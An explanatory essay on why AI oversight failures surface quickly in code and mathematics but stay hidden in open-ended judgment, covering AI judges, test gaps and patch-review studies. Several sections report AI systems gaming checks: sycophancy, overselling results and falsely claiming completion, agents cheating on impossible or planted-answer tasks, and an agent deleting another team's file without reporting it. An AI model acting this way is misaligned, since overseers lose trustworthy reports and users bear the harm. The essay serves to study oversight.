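# Why oversight failures surface loudly in code and mathematics but quietly in open-ended judgment

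## What makes an oversight failure loud or quiet?

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking its work, with the power to accept or reject it. The overseer is the person, team or automated judge that decides whether an output earns a reward in training or reaches the people who asked for it. Overseers sometimes approve work that is wrong. A faulty program may crash the same afternoon, but faulty advice about a career or a merger may never be recognized as faulty.

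During training, developers turn verdicts into signals that shape the model's later behaviour. Some of these signals are very easy to produce. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The rules settle who won, so a computer can issue the reward after every game. No such rules exist for a text summary, which should be accurate, coherent and interesting. Readers differ over what interests them, so developers rely on people's opinions, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, developers typically train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model towards answers that score well. One side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its user more than the facts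 warrant.

Code and mathematics allow other methods. Developers can run a program on test cases and reward the model when it passes. The information gained from running a program, such as error messages, test results and behaviour in use, is called execution feedback. A mathematics exercise may have an answer key, and a proof in a formal language can be checked by a formal checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean cannot check a proof sketch, which is an outline in ordinary language that leaves steps to the reader, so a person has to read it.

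For open-ended work, another AI model now often reads and scores the answer, in many cases against a rubric (a list of written criteria). According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, developers use such judges to compare models, supply rewards in reinforcement learning and select synthetic training data. Developers also use AI judges to check whether models behave as intended. In his essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that in the company's best overall measure of this, one AI agent tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and a separate AI judge evaluates the transcript. Leike calls the measure very imperfect.

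In 2025, people still did most of the checking after release. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 AI agents in production or pilot use, where an agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Of these systems, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used AI judges and 42% used rule-based checks, with many using more than one method. Most of the agents (68%) took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

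### The model's error and the overseer's error

A model's wrong answer becomes an oversight failure only when the overseer accepts or rewards it. Model errors and oversight failures have different causes, and one can decrease while the other increases.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) uses separate rates for the model's errors and the overseer's. The model's raw error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The overseer's rate, which the paper calls the blind spot and others call the false positive rate, is the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer judges to be right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. If a model errs on 30% of questions and its overseer accepts 10% of those errors, wrong answers get through on 3% of questions. If the model's error rate halves to 15% but the overseer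 accepts 40% of the errors, that figure doubles to 6%.

Something like that second overseer turned up in their measurements. They gave school mathematics problems to models of increasing size and asked one fixed AI judge whether each solution was correct, without showing it the answer key. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The bigger model made fewer mistakes, but subtler ones. (All these models are small by current standards, and the three largest did not differ reliably from one another.)

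Human overseers miss errors too. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a log of an agent's steps overlooked small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The work they review may also look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Sometimes the cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the developers wanted. These are the model's errors, and they become oversight failures when someone approves the work.

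### Four conditions for a loud failure

An oversight failure is loud when a signal independent of the overseer's opinion soon contradicts the overseer's judgment, people can trace the signal to the output, and competent people agree on what it shows. It is quiet when no such signal appears, or when one appears only late and people can't trace it to the output.

Independence is the least obvious of these. A faulty web server can crash even if a reviewer approved its code. A second reading by the same reviewer, or by another copy of the same AI judge, is a much weaker check because whatever hid the error the first time will probably hide it again. The same check can be either the overseer or the independent signal, depending on how it is used. If a program is rewarded for passing tests, the tests are the overseer, and another signal, such as a user's complaint, is needed to expose any bug they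 miss. If a person approved the program before the tests ran, the tests are the independent signal.

Even a real outcome may not be independent of the judgment it is used to check. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands. The patients did fall ill, but his checking had spread the disease.

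Delayed feedback also makes failures quieter. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate for its effect on a population. In the meantime, the overseer keeps approving similar diets. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get plenty of such feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They grow confident anyway, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Slow feedback therefore both delays the correction of one mistake and leaves the overseer no better at catching the next.

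Even a prompt sign of failure may not identify the cause. When a program crashes, the error message often gives the file and line. Suppose instead that a shop closes a year after its owner adopted an AI system's plan. The shop also faced a new competitor, a rent increase and a wet summer that year, and the owner may have followed only half the plan, so the closure, though public and indisputable, is weak evidence about the plan.

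Finally, people may trace the signal to the output and still disagree about what the signal means. Some readers find an essay moving, and others find it too sentimental. When a new policy disappoints, its critics blame the idea, while its supporters blame officials for carrying it out half-heartedly. If competent people disagree like this, the overseer who approved the essay or the policy has no particular reason to withdraw that approval.

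Wei's better-known list has five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Agreement and speed are also among the four conditions. The rest of the two lists differs because Wei describes the check that produces a verdict, while the four conditions describe what happens after a verdict has gone wrong. Running thousands of checks at once matters for training, but one crash is enough to expose a bug. Wei's list leaves out traceability because a training check starts from the output, so there is nothing to trace.

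Loudness comes in degrees. A security hole found three years after release, in code that everyone can read, falls between loud and quiet because it was discovered late but can be traced to a specific line.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Whether the four conditions hold depends a good deal on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, taken from a 2024 post by Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

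A task can have fuzzy criteria and still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for what makes part of the image a bus. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and they worry that AI safety research contains many of them. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because the errors partly cancel, but ten reviewers who share a blind spot will approve the same bad output with more assurance than one would. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted with little evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. The idea was dislodged only by Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

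*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimated how often experienced AI safety researchers would prefer the same research proposal out of two, based on the scores they gave. Before any discussion, the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and only judgments held with strong confidence were counted. Keeping only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale brought it to 77%. Some of the original disagreement arose because one person had misread a proposal, and some was about whether a technique would work at all. The higher figures come partly from leaving out contested cases, which an overseer cannot do in daily work.

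Even full agreement would not have shown which proposals were any good. That requires ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to compare a verdict. In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) says that fuzzy tasks have a ground truth but it is usually out of reach, and that some may have no single correct answer. He names two established substitutes, which are to try the thing, as when a developer runs a piece of code, and to pay someone more expert for a better opinion. Both are limited, because experts run out as tasks get harder and trying an agent's plan to see whether it is harmful could hurt someone.

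Failures tend to be loud on crisp tasks and quiet on fuzzy ones, but there are exceptions, because crispness is a property of the task and loudness depends on what follows a particular mistake. A bug in a program that nobody runs is a quiet failure on a crisp task. A photo service that labels a bus as a horse has failed loudly on a fuzzy task, since the first user to look will notice. Tasks can also be awkward for reasons other than fuzziness, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" lumps together several quite different problems.

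### A thousand approvals in code and in advice

The difference between loud and quiet failures matters to anyone who judges an AI system by its record. Suppose one overseer approves 1,000 programs and another approves 1,000 pieces of advice, and 100 of each are wrong. If later signals expose 90 of the wrong programs but only 5 of the wrong pieces of advice, the record will make the advice look more reliable than the code, even though the error rates are the same.

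| | Approved | Wrong | Exposed later | Error rate on record | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 9% | 10% |
| Advice | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Advice, a year later | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 0.4% | 20% |

Suppose 100 programs and 100 pieces of advice are wrong, and that 90% of the errors in code are discovered but only 5% of those in advice. Advice then looks eighteen times safer in the record of known failures, although both produced the same number of wrong outputs. If developers repair the errors they find, code becomes the safer of the two, because 10 wrong programs remain in use, compared with 95 wrong pieces of advice.

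The last row shows a worse case, in which wrong advice doubles to 200 cases while the share that comes to light drops from 5% to 2%. Four cases surface instead of five, so the record looks a fifth better even though there are twice as many errors. With that many errors, any exposure rate below 2.5% would make the record look better than before.

Rajput and colleagues measured a gap of this sort. A cheap model answered mathematics questions, a second model checked the answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrections to the answers that the checker had rejected. By the checker's estimate, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3% in every round. Measured against the answer key, it ranged from 14% to 32%, and the retraining was making the cheap model worse. This was a single training run with a small model, so the round-by-round pattern may not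 repeat, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. The cause also differs from that in the advice example, where independent signals were rare but did exist. Here, every figure on the dashboard depended on the same checker that missed the errors. The researchers could see the decline because they had withheld an answer key from the checker, but as they point out, a genuinely fuzzy task has no answer key.

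## Why does wrong code usually show itself?

Programmers can test a program by running it, even though they rarely have a complete answer key to check their work against. Whether the program crashes does not depend on whether a reviewer liked the code.

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters the traffic with lists of rules. Each rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second list of rules, and a function then stores the results in a record attached to the rule. According to Cloudflare's (2025) account of an outage on 5 December 2025, the function was written as if this record always existed. When engineers switched off an "execute" rule, the second list did not run, so there was no record. The function tried to write to it anyway, and visitors got an error page. People probably wrote this function, since the fault had gone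 undetected for many years, but the checks described below work the same way on code from an AI agent.

### From the parser to the rollback

The parser compares a program's text with its language's grammar. Cloudflare wrote the function in Lua, where a block that opens with "if" must close with "end". If the programmer had forgotten the "end", the file would have failed to load and the error would have appeared in a fraction of a second. The function was grammatical, so the parser accepted it.

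A type checker, usually part of the compiler that turns source code into a runnable program, checks that the code uses each piece of data in a way that fits its type. It reports an error when a program adds a name to a number, for instance, or uses a record that may be missing. Standard Lua has no such check. The error did not occur in Cloudflare's newer version of the same software, which is written in Rust, a language with strict types.

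For short programs these checks take seconds. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), which tested AI-written TypeScript code, allowed five seconds for compiling and five for running the tests. The compiler's message also describes the error, so developers can give the model the message and the faulty code and ask for a correction, as *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) did.

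Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, such as adding 20% to a price instead of taking 20% off. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If the price is £50, the output should be £40, but the function returns £60, so the test fails. A unit test that switched off an "execute" rule would have exposed Cloudflare's bug, but evidently nobody had run one.

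Integration tests run several parts of a program together and compare the result with the expected behaviour, which can come from a specification, an older version or a different program that does the same job. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, used all three sources to test AI agents' work on long programming tasks. They ran Lua's official test suite on an agent's Lua interpreter, compared a new database engine with the established SQLite, and replayed recordings of an old web application against its modernized version. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations, but their programs failed the outside tests.

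Automated runs of this kind are often short, although large test suites can take hours. DEVOPSdigest's *Git Shipping Faster* reports a median of under three minutes in 2025 industry figures.

When the checks run before approval, they keep wrong code from becoming an oversight failure. Many teams also run them afterwards on the main branch, the shared copy of the code that receives finished changes. CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for these runs, found in February that only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded and that a typical team needed 72 minutes to get the branch passing again. The success rate rose to 76.7% in the second quarter, according to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported that by August teams were also repairing broken main branches sooner. Some failed runs come from unreliable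 tests or equipment, so these figures overstate how often an approval was wrong, but they do show that automated checks routinely reject approved code within an hour.

Once software is in use, monitoring programs compare its behaviour with limits that engineers have set, such as the share of requests that may end in an error. Cloudflare's engineers switched off the rule at 08:47, and by 08:48 the change had reached the whole network. At 08:50, automated alerts triggered by the network's behaviour, not by anyone's judgment of the code, led them to declare an incident. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

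Monitors catch most failures in ordinary cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people were the first to detect only 13.7% of incidents in such services, but 38.3% in services that provide generative AI. One likely reason is that a bad answer from a language model does not produce an error code.

When users report problems, they are comparing what the software did with what they wanted. Their reports are slower than monitors, but they cover problems that nobody thought to measure. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found little overlap between the failures that operators announced and those that users reported, partly because operators rarely publish all their failures. Users are also much more likely to complain than to praise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's AI models,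 used an AI judge to classify more than 500,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. When the work was right, the engineers mostly moved on to the next request.

Finally, engineers can undo a change by restoring the previous version, which is called a rollback. Cloudflare reverted its change at 09:11 and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the trouble began. A rollback also helps identify the cause, because if the errors stop when the change is removed, the change very probably triggered them. If a shop fails after following an AI system's plan, the owner can't test whether the plan was the cause by running the same year again without it.

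### Finding the line at fault

When a program crashes, it usually leaves a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the file and line each had reached. Cloudflare's error message was shorter, but it included the file, the line number (314), and the fault, which was an attempt to use a field called "execute" that had no value.

A program does not always crash at the line that caused the problem. Cloudflare had another outage on 18 November 2025, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes according to Cloudflare (2025). A change to a database's permissions triggered it, according to Prince (2025) in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. The database then wrote duplicate entries into a file, which doubled in size and exceeded the limit of the program that read it. The crash message, quoted by Willison (2025), identified the failed operation but not the database change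 two steps earlier. The program was written in Rust, whose strict types do not rule out every crash.

To find the cause of a crash, engineers try to reproduce it. A program that gets the same input in the same state will usually do the same thing, so they can replay the failure, change one detail and see whether it goes away. Some tests are "flaky", meaning they fail and then pass with no change to the code. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), a study of 10,000 builds of the Chromium web browser, separated flaky failures from real faults by rerunning tests. If a test kept failing on the same build, the researchers counted it as revealing a fault. This method takes little effort but is imperfect, since a real bug that depends on timing can also come and go.

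Engineers can also search the version history, a record of every change to the program. *Fail Fast* (2015) describes a way to do this, called bisection. Suppose the program worked 1,024 changes ago and fails today. The engineer tests the version halfway between. If that version fails, the faulty change is in the older half, and otherwise it is in the newer half. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests are enough to find the faulty one. At three minutes a test, the search takes half an hour, and it identifies both the change and the reviewer who approved it.

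Bisection finds the change that triggered a failure, but that change may not contain the mistake. On 5 December, bisection would have led to the switched-off rule, whereas the line number led to the much older function. Diagnosis is harder in large systems. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes it in cloud services as slow work, in which expert teams go back and forth over messy data from many sources. Still, those teams have data to examine and can test a suspected cause.

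### How soon mistakes surface after approval

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by a Google research programme, asked how long it takes to restore service after a change damages it. About 21% of respondents said they restore it within an hour, 57% within a day, and 85% within a week. These are respondents' own estimates, and they count from when the service degrades, so they leave out any time a fault went unnoticed before that.

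*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked changes made by AI coding agents after popular open-source projects had accepted them, mostly in the first half of 2025. Of the 4,505 changes followed for a full 30 days, 4.5% received a later fix for a problem the change itself had introduced. Half of the fixes made within the 30 days came in the first week. In the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were about 1.6 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

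When accepted, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as those that did not. The main exception was that, within a project, changes made up of more separate edits needed more fixes. What happened after acceptance therefore provided information that was hard to get from the change itself. Repair was also easy to attempt, and in about 70% of cases the agent that had made the change also submitted the fix. However, the 4.5% counts only discovered faults, so, like the 9% for code in the earlier table, it is a lower bound on how many approvals were wrong.

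### The arithmetic of testing

One developer told DORA that code is "very binary", in that it either works or it doesn't. That is true of a single run, but a program may work on nearly every input and fail on a few. The number of inputs it fails on largely determines how soon anyone finds out.

Suppose a defect affects a share *p* of all inputs. A test on a random input misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test finds it is therefore

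1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 300 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million | 1 |

It takes about 3/*p* random tests to have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects a fraction *p* of inputs. Three hundred tests are therefore enough for a fault that affects one input in a hundred, but they will almost certainly miss one that affects one in a million.

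Ordinary use continues to expose faults after testing ends. A service that handles ten million requests a day will hit the one-in-a-million fault about ten times on its first day. If people or monitors recognize only a share *d* of the failures, the formula needs *pd* in place of *p*. For a crash, *d* is close to 1, but for an invoice that is wrong by a few pence, it may be closer to 0.01. A fault on one invoice in a hundred is then as hard to find as a crash on one in 10,000.

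The formula assumes that the tests are random, independent and similar to later use, and real tests seldom are. Programmers deliberately try empty lists and negative numbers, which can expose a fault that ordinary inputs would almost never reach. But 300 tests that closely resemble one another may reveal no more than a handful of independent ones. The conditions of use can also change. For years nobody at Cloudflare had switched off an "execute" rule, so *p* for its bug was zero and no amount of traffic could have revealed it. When somebody did switch one off, almost every request to the affected websites failed.

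### Three qualities of a verification signal

*The Verification Horizon* judges training reward signals, such as tests, by three qualities. Scalability means that developers can produce enough of the signal for training with few resources. Faithfulness is how well the signal reflects what the user really intends. Robustness is whether the signal stays faithful across varied and hostile inputs, and as the model gets better at exploiting the signal's weaknesses.

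Tests scale very well. The Qwen team's automated system takes a real bug fix and its accompanying tests from the code-sharing site GitHub, then restores the program to its state before the fix. It accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. A computer can then use them to grade any number of attempts.

Tests are weakest at checking faithfulness, because they cover only what the Qwen team calls "a thin layer of intent". They can also pass a bad program or fail a good one. The team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the task, and others that required the output to contain a typing error because the original program had contained it. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI review of a sample of tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, in which human reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. A failed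 test is therefore a good reason to recheck an approval, but the test itself may be at fault.

The Qwen team rates tests as fairly robust. When AI judges scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, models in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Such padding does not help a program pass a test, because the result depends on what the program does. However, stronger models do find other ways to pass without solving the task.

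Of the alternatives, the team considers AI judges scalable and faithful but easier to exploit, and human experts faithful and robust but too scarce to grade at scale. It knows of no signal that is scalable, faithful and robust. For web pages, it ended up having a program click through the finished page while an AI judge scored what happened, because a page can load without errors and still have broken animations or an ugly layout.

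## When does wrong code pass its tests?

Tests cover only the inputs and results that somebody thought to include, so wrong code can pass all of them. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch (a set of edits). The tests that accompanied the human developers' fix serve as the overseer, and the patch counts as a success if it passes them.

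OpenAI's reviewers had already removed tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025). A test that accepts bad patches is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to imagine a mistake that nobody has made yet.

### Inputs that nobody tested

One of the 500 tasks is to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, gives a password to the program that connects to a database. The new code has to put the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another when starting it. An environment variable can hold only text, so the human developers' fix converts the password to text first. Without that step, a password stored as a number causes an error.

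The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 AI-written patches that left out the conversion to text and still passed, including one from the agent at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. The arithmetic of random testing doesn't help here, because a thousand more text passwords would also have missed the fault.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They then wrote stronger tests, and 2,184 of the patches, about one in five, failed them. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

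Their system uses a language model, GPT-5, to write the extra tests. Some target lines that the patch affects but that no existing test runs. Running these lines achieves little on its own, since a test can run a faulty line and still pass, as the test with "secret" did.

The system therefore also writes wrong patches on purpose. The model adds a subtle fault to the human fix, producing a "mutant" that must still pass the original tests. For the Django task, a mutant could be the human fix with the text conversion removed. Three language models vote on whether the mutant behaves the same way as the human fix. If they decide it doesn't, and it passes every test written so far, the tests have a gap. The model then writes a test that the mutant fails, in this case by trying a numeric password. Any agent's patch with the same mistake will also fail that test.

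Mutants can also show that a test is too strict. If the models classify a mutant as equivalent to the human fix but it fails a test, the system loosens that test. The first batch of extra tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251.

The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the extra tests for 53 of them required details of the human fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without the rejections on those 53 tasks, 1,683 remain, which is still 15% of the patches.

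The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches. Nearly half had faulty logic, and about a third handled the main case but missed others. Harder tasks did not have better tests. The best agent solved 46% of the full SWE-bench Pro benchmark, and on a sample of 150 of its tasks, the stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

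### Patches that misread what people wanted

Wang and colleagues found a simpler weakness in the benchmark. It runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests on 877 successful patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed because they had broken something the project already tested for.

To find mistakes that even the full set of tests missed, PatchDiff compares the agent's patch with the human fix. A language model reads both and tries to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each such test 20 times on both versions to exclude flaky results. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

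A patch can differ from the human fix and still be right. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand, using the bug report, both versions of the code and the test results. They judged 22 to be definitely wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From the definite cases, they estimate that about 11% of all successful patches are wrong. This is well below Yu and colleagues' figure of one in five, but it leaves out every undecided case. The two studies also used different agents and different ways of finding errors.

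One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected some ordinary points with an error saying their coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch made SymPy skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error described in the bug report, and the tests passed. But the developers wanted a check that worked, and SymPy would now also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

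The undecided cases are harder. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed because the agent changed something the human developers left alone, for example by adding a check or handling a special case. Only 4 differed because the agent left something out. An extra check might be a sensible precaution or an unwanted restriction, depending on what the project's developers want, and the tests and bug report may not make that clear. Wang and colleagues say the benchmark needs better-specified issues.

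### Working code that maintainers turn down

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, or "merge". In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Five models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, wrote the patches. METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

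The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, although their projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches win approval 34% of the time scores 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval.

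The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they did not fix the bug, some because they fixed it but broke other code, and others because they worked but were badly written, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without properly fixing the bug. The maintainers approved Claude 4 Opus's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

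"About half" includes working code that the maintainers thought untidy, so it is not an estimate of how much code was wrong. METR also does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after reading the reviewers' comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model is now more than a year old.

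Much of the disagreement over the human fixes seems to have been about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated these fixes 90% of the way to acceptable, even though they rejected about a third of them. Whether code is good enough to merge is usually less clear-cut than whether it works, and experienced maintainers may answer differently from those who made the original decision.

An earlier METR study shows in more detail what tests leave out. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as is. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes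 on average to fix such a patch.

Poorly written code is probably the hardest of these problems to notice. If another programmer loses an afternoon to a confusing function next year, no error message will appear, and the programmer will have trouble saying how much of the lost time was due to that one patch.

| Study | Patches that had passed the tests | Further check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
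| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | All of the projects' own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Comparison with the human fix, then inspection of a sample | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Stronger AI-written tests | 19.8% |
| METR | Patches from five models | Review by maintainers | About half (adjusted) |

### Security holes

Most tests check that a program does what it should, so they can miss a security hole, which usually lets the program do something else as well. Suppose an AI agent builds a web page where customers can look up an order. The test enters 1047, and order 1047 appears. But the agent's code copies whatever the customer types straight into a database command, so someone who types a piece of database code instead of a number can read everybody's orders. Neither the test nor months of ordinary use will expose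 the fault, because the page works for honest customers.

The earlier formula for random tests is misleading here, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. Tests and ordinary users are very unlikely to trigger a hole that only one input in a trillion exposes, but an attacker who works out that input can use it every time and has good reason to keep it secret.

People wrote insecure code long before AI did, and some of their mistakes lasted for decades. Bash is a program that runs typed commands on most Linux computers. Other programs can pass it a function in an environment variable. Bash read the function correctly, but if more text followed the function, Bash ran that text as a command too. Many web servers put text from visitors into environment variables, so a visitor to a vulnerable site could take control of the server. The fault, now known as Shellshock, entered the code in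 1989, and Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist, found it in September 2014.

For 25 years, Shellshock was a quiet failure in code that anyone could read. It became loud almost at once when Chazelas's discovery became public, because anyone could type a single line to see whether their own computer was affected. Attacks began within a day or so. Proving that a program has no security holes is extremely difficult, but confirming a particular one is often easy, because whoever claims to have found it can demonstrate the attack.

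### Counting the cheats

Agents sometimes pass tests by cheating. In its earlier study, METR found several runs in which the agent had looked up the human developers' fix on GitHub, and excluded those runs from the results. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for solving a task with information that the agent was not supposed to have and that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate.

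Cheating is hard to count because honest and dishonest passes receive the same score. Finding it requires reading the record of what the agent did. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read these records, and checked the model against examples of cheating that people had already identified. The model may still miss some cases, so the institute describes its figures as lower bounds.

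Identifying cheating takes much less interpretation when the task is impossible. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, but one of the tests expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A program that follows the instructions will fail that test, so an agent that passes all the tests must have cheated, perhaps by writing a special case for 2 + 2 or by editing the test. The researchers can count the passes to measure cheating, provided they are sure the task is impossible.

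Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, on impossible coding tasks. A developer's summary, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces the results from the system card, the safety report published with the model. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when the prompt told it not to. The older Opus 4.6 also tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, but the instruction reduced its rate only to 37.5%. Every rate in the results table is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 runs for each. If so, small differences between models could be due to chance, but the fall from 45% to 12.5% would be hard to explain that way.

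An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so 45% is a poor guide to how often it would cheat in ordinary work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) count cheats in a way that also works on solvable tasks. They gave models puzzles and word games along with a set of files, in which they planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Their software records a cheat whenever a model opens that file, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour. In most of the games, models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. In a series of word games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

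The method can catch only the cheats the researchers planted, and results from games may not carry over to programming. But if cheating does increase with difficulty, impossible tasks will tend to produce unusually high rates of cheating.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who switches models could therefore go from rarely encountering cheating to encountering it in most runs.

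Gray Swan's definition of cheating extends beyond tests. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion. If the only check is how much space is free, the agent passes. The other team will probably find out the next time it needs the file.

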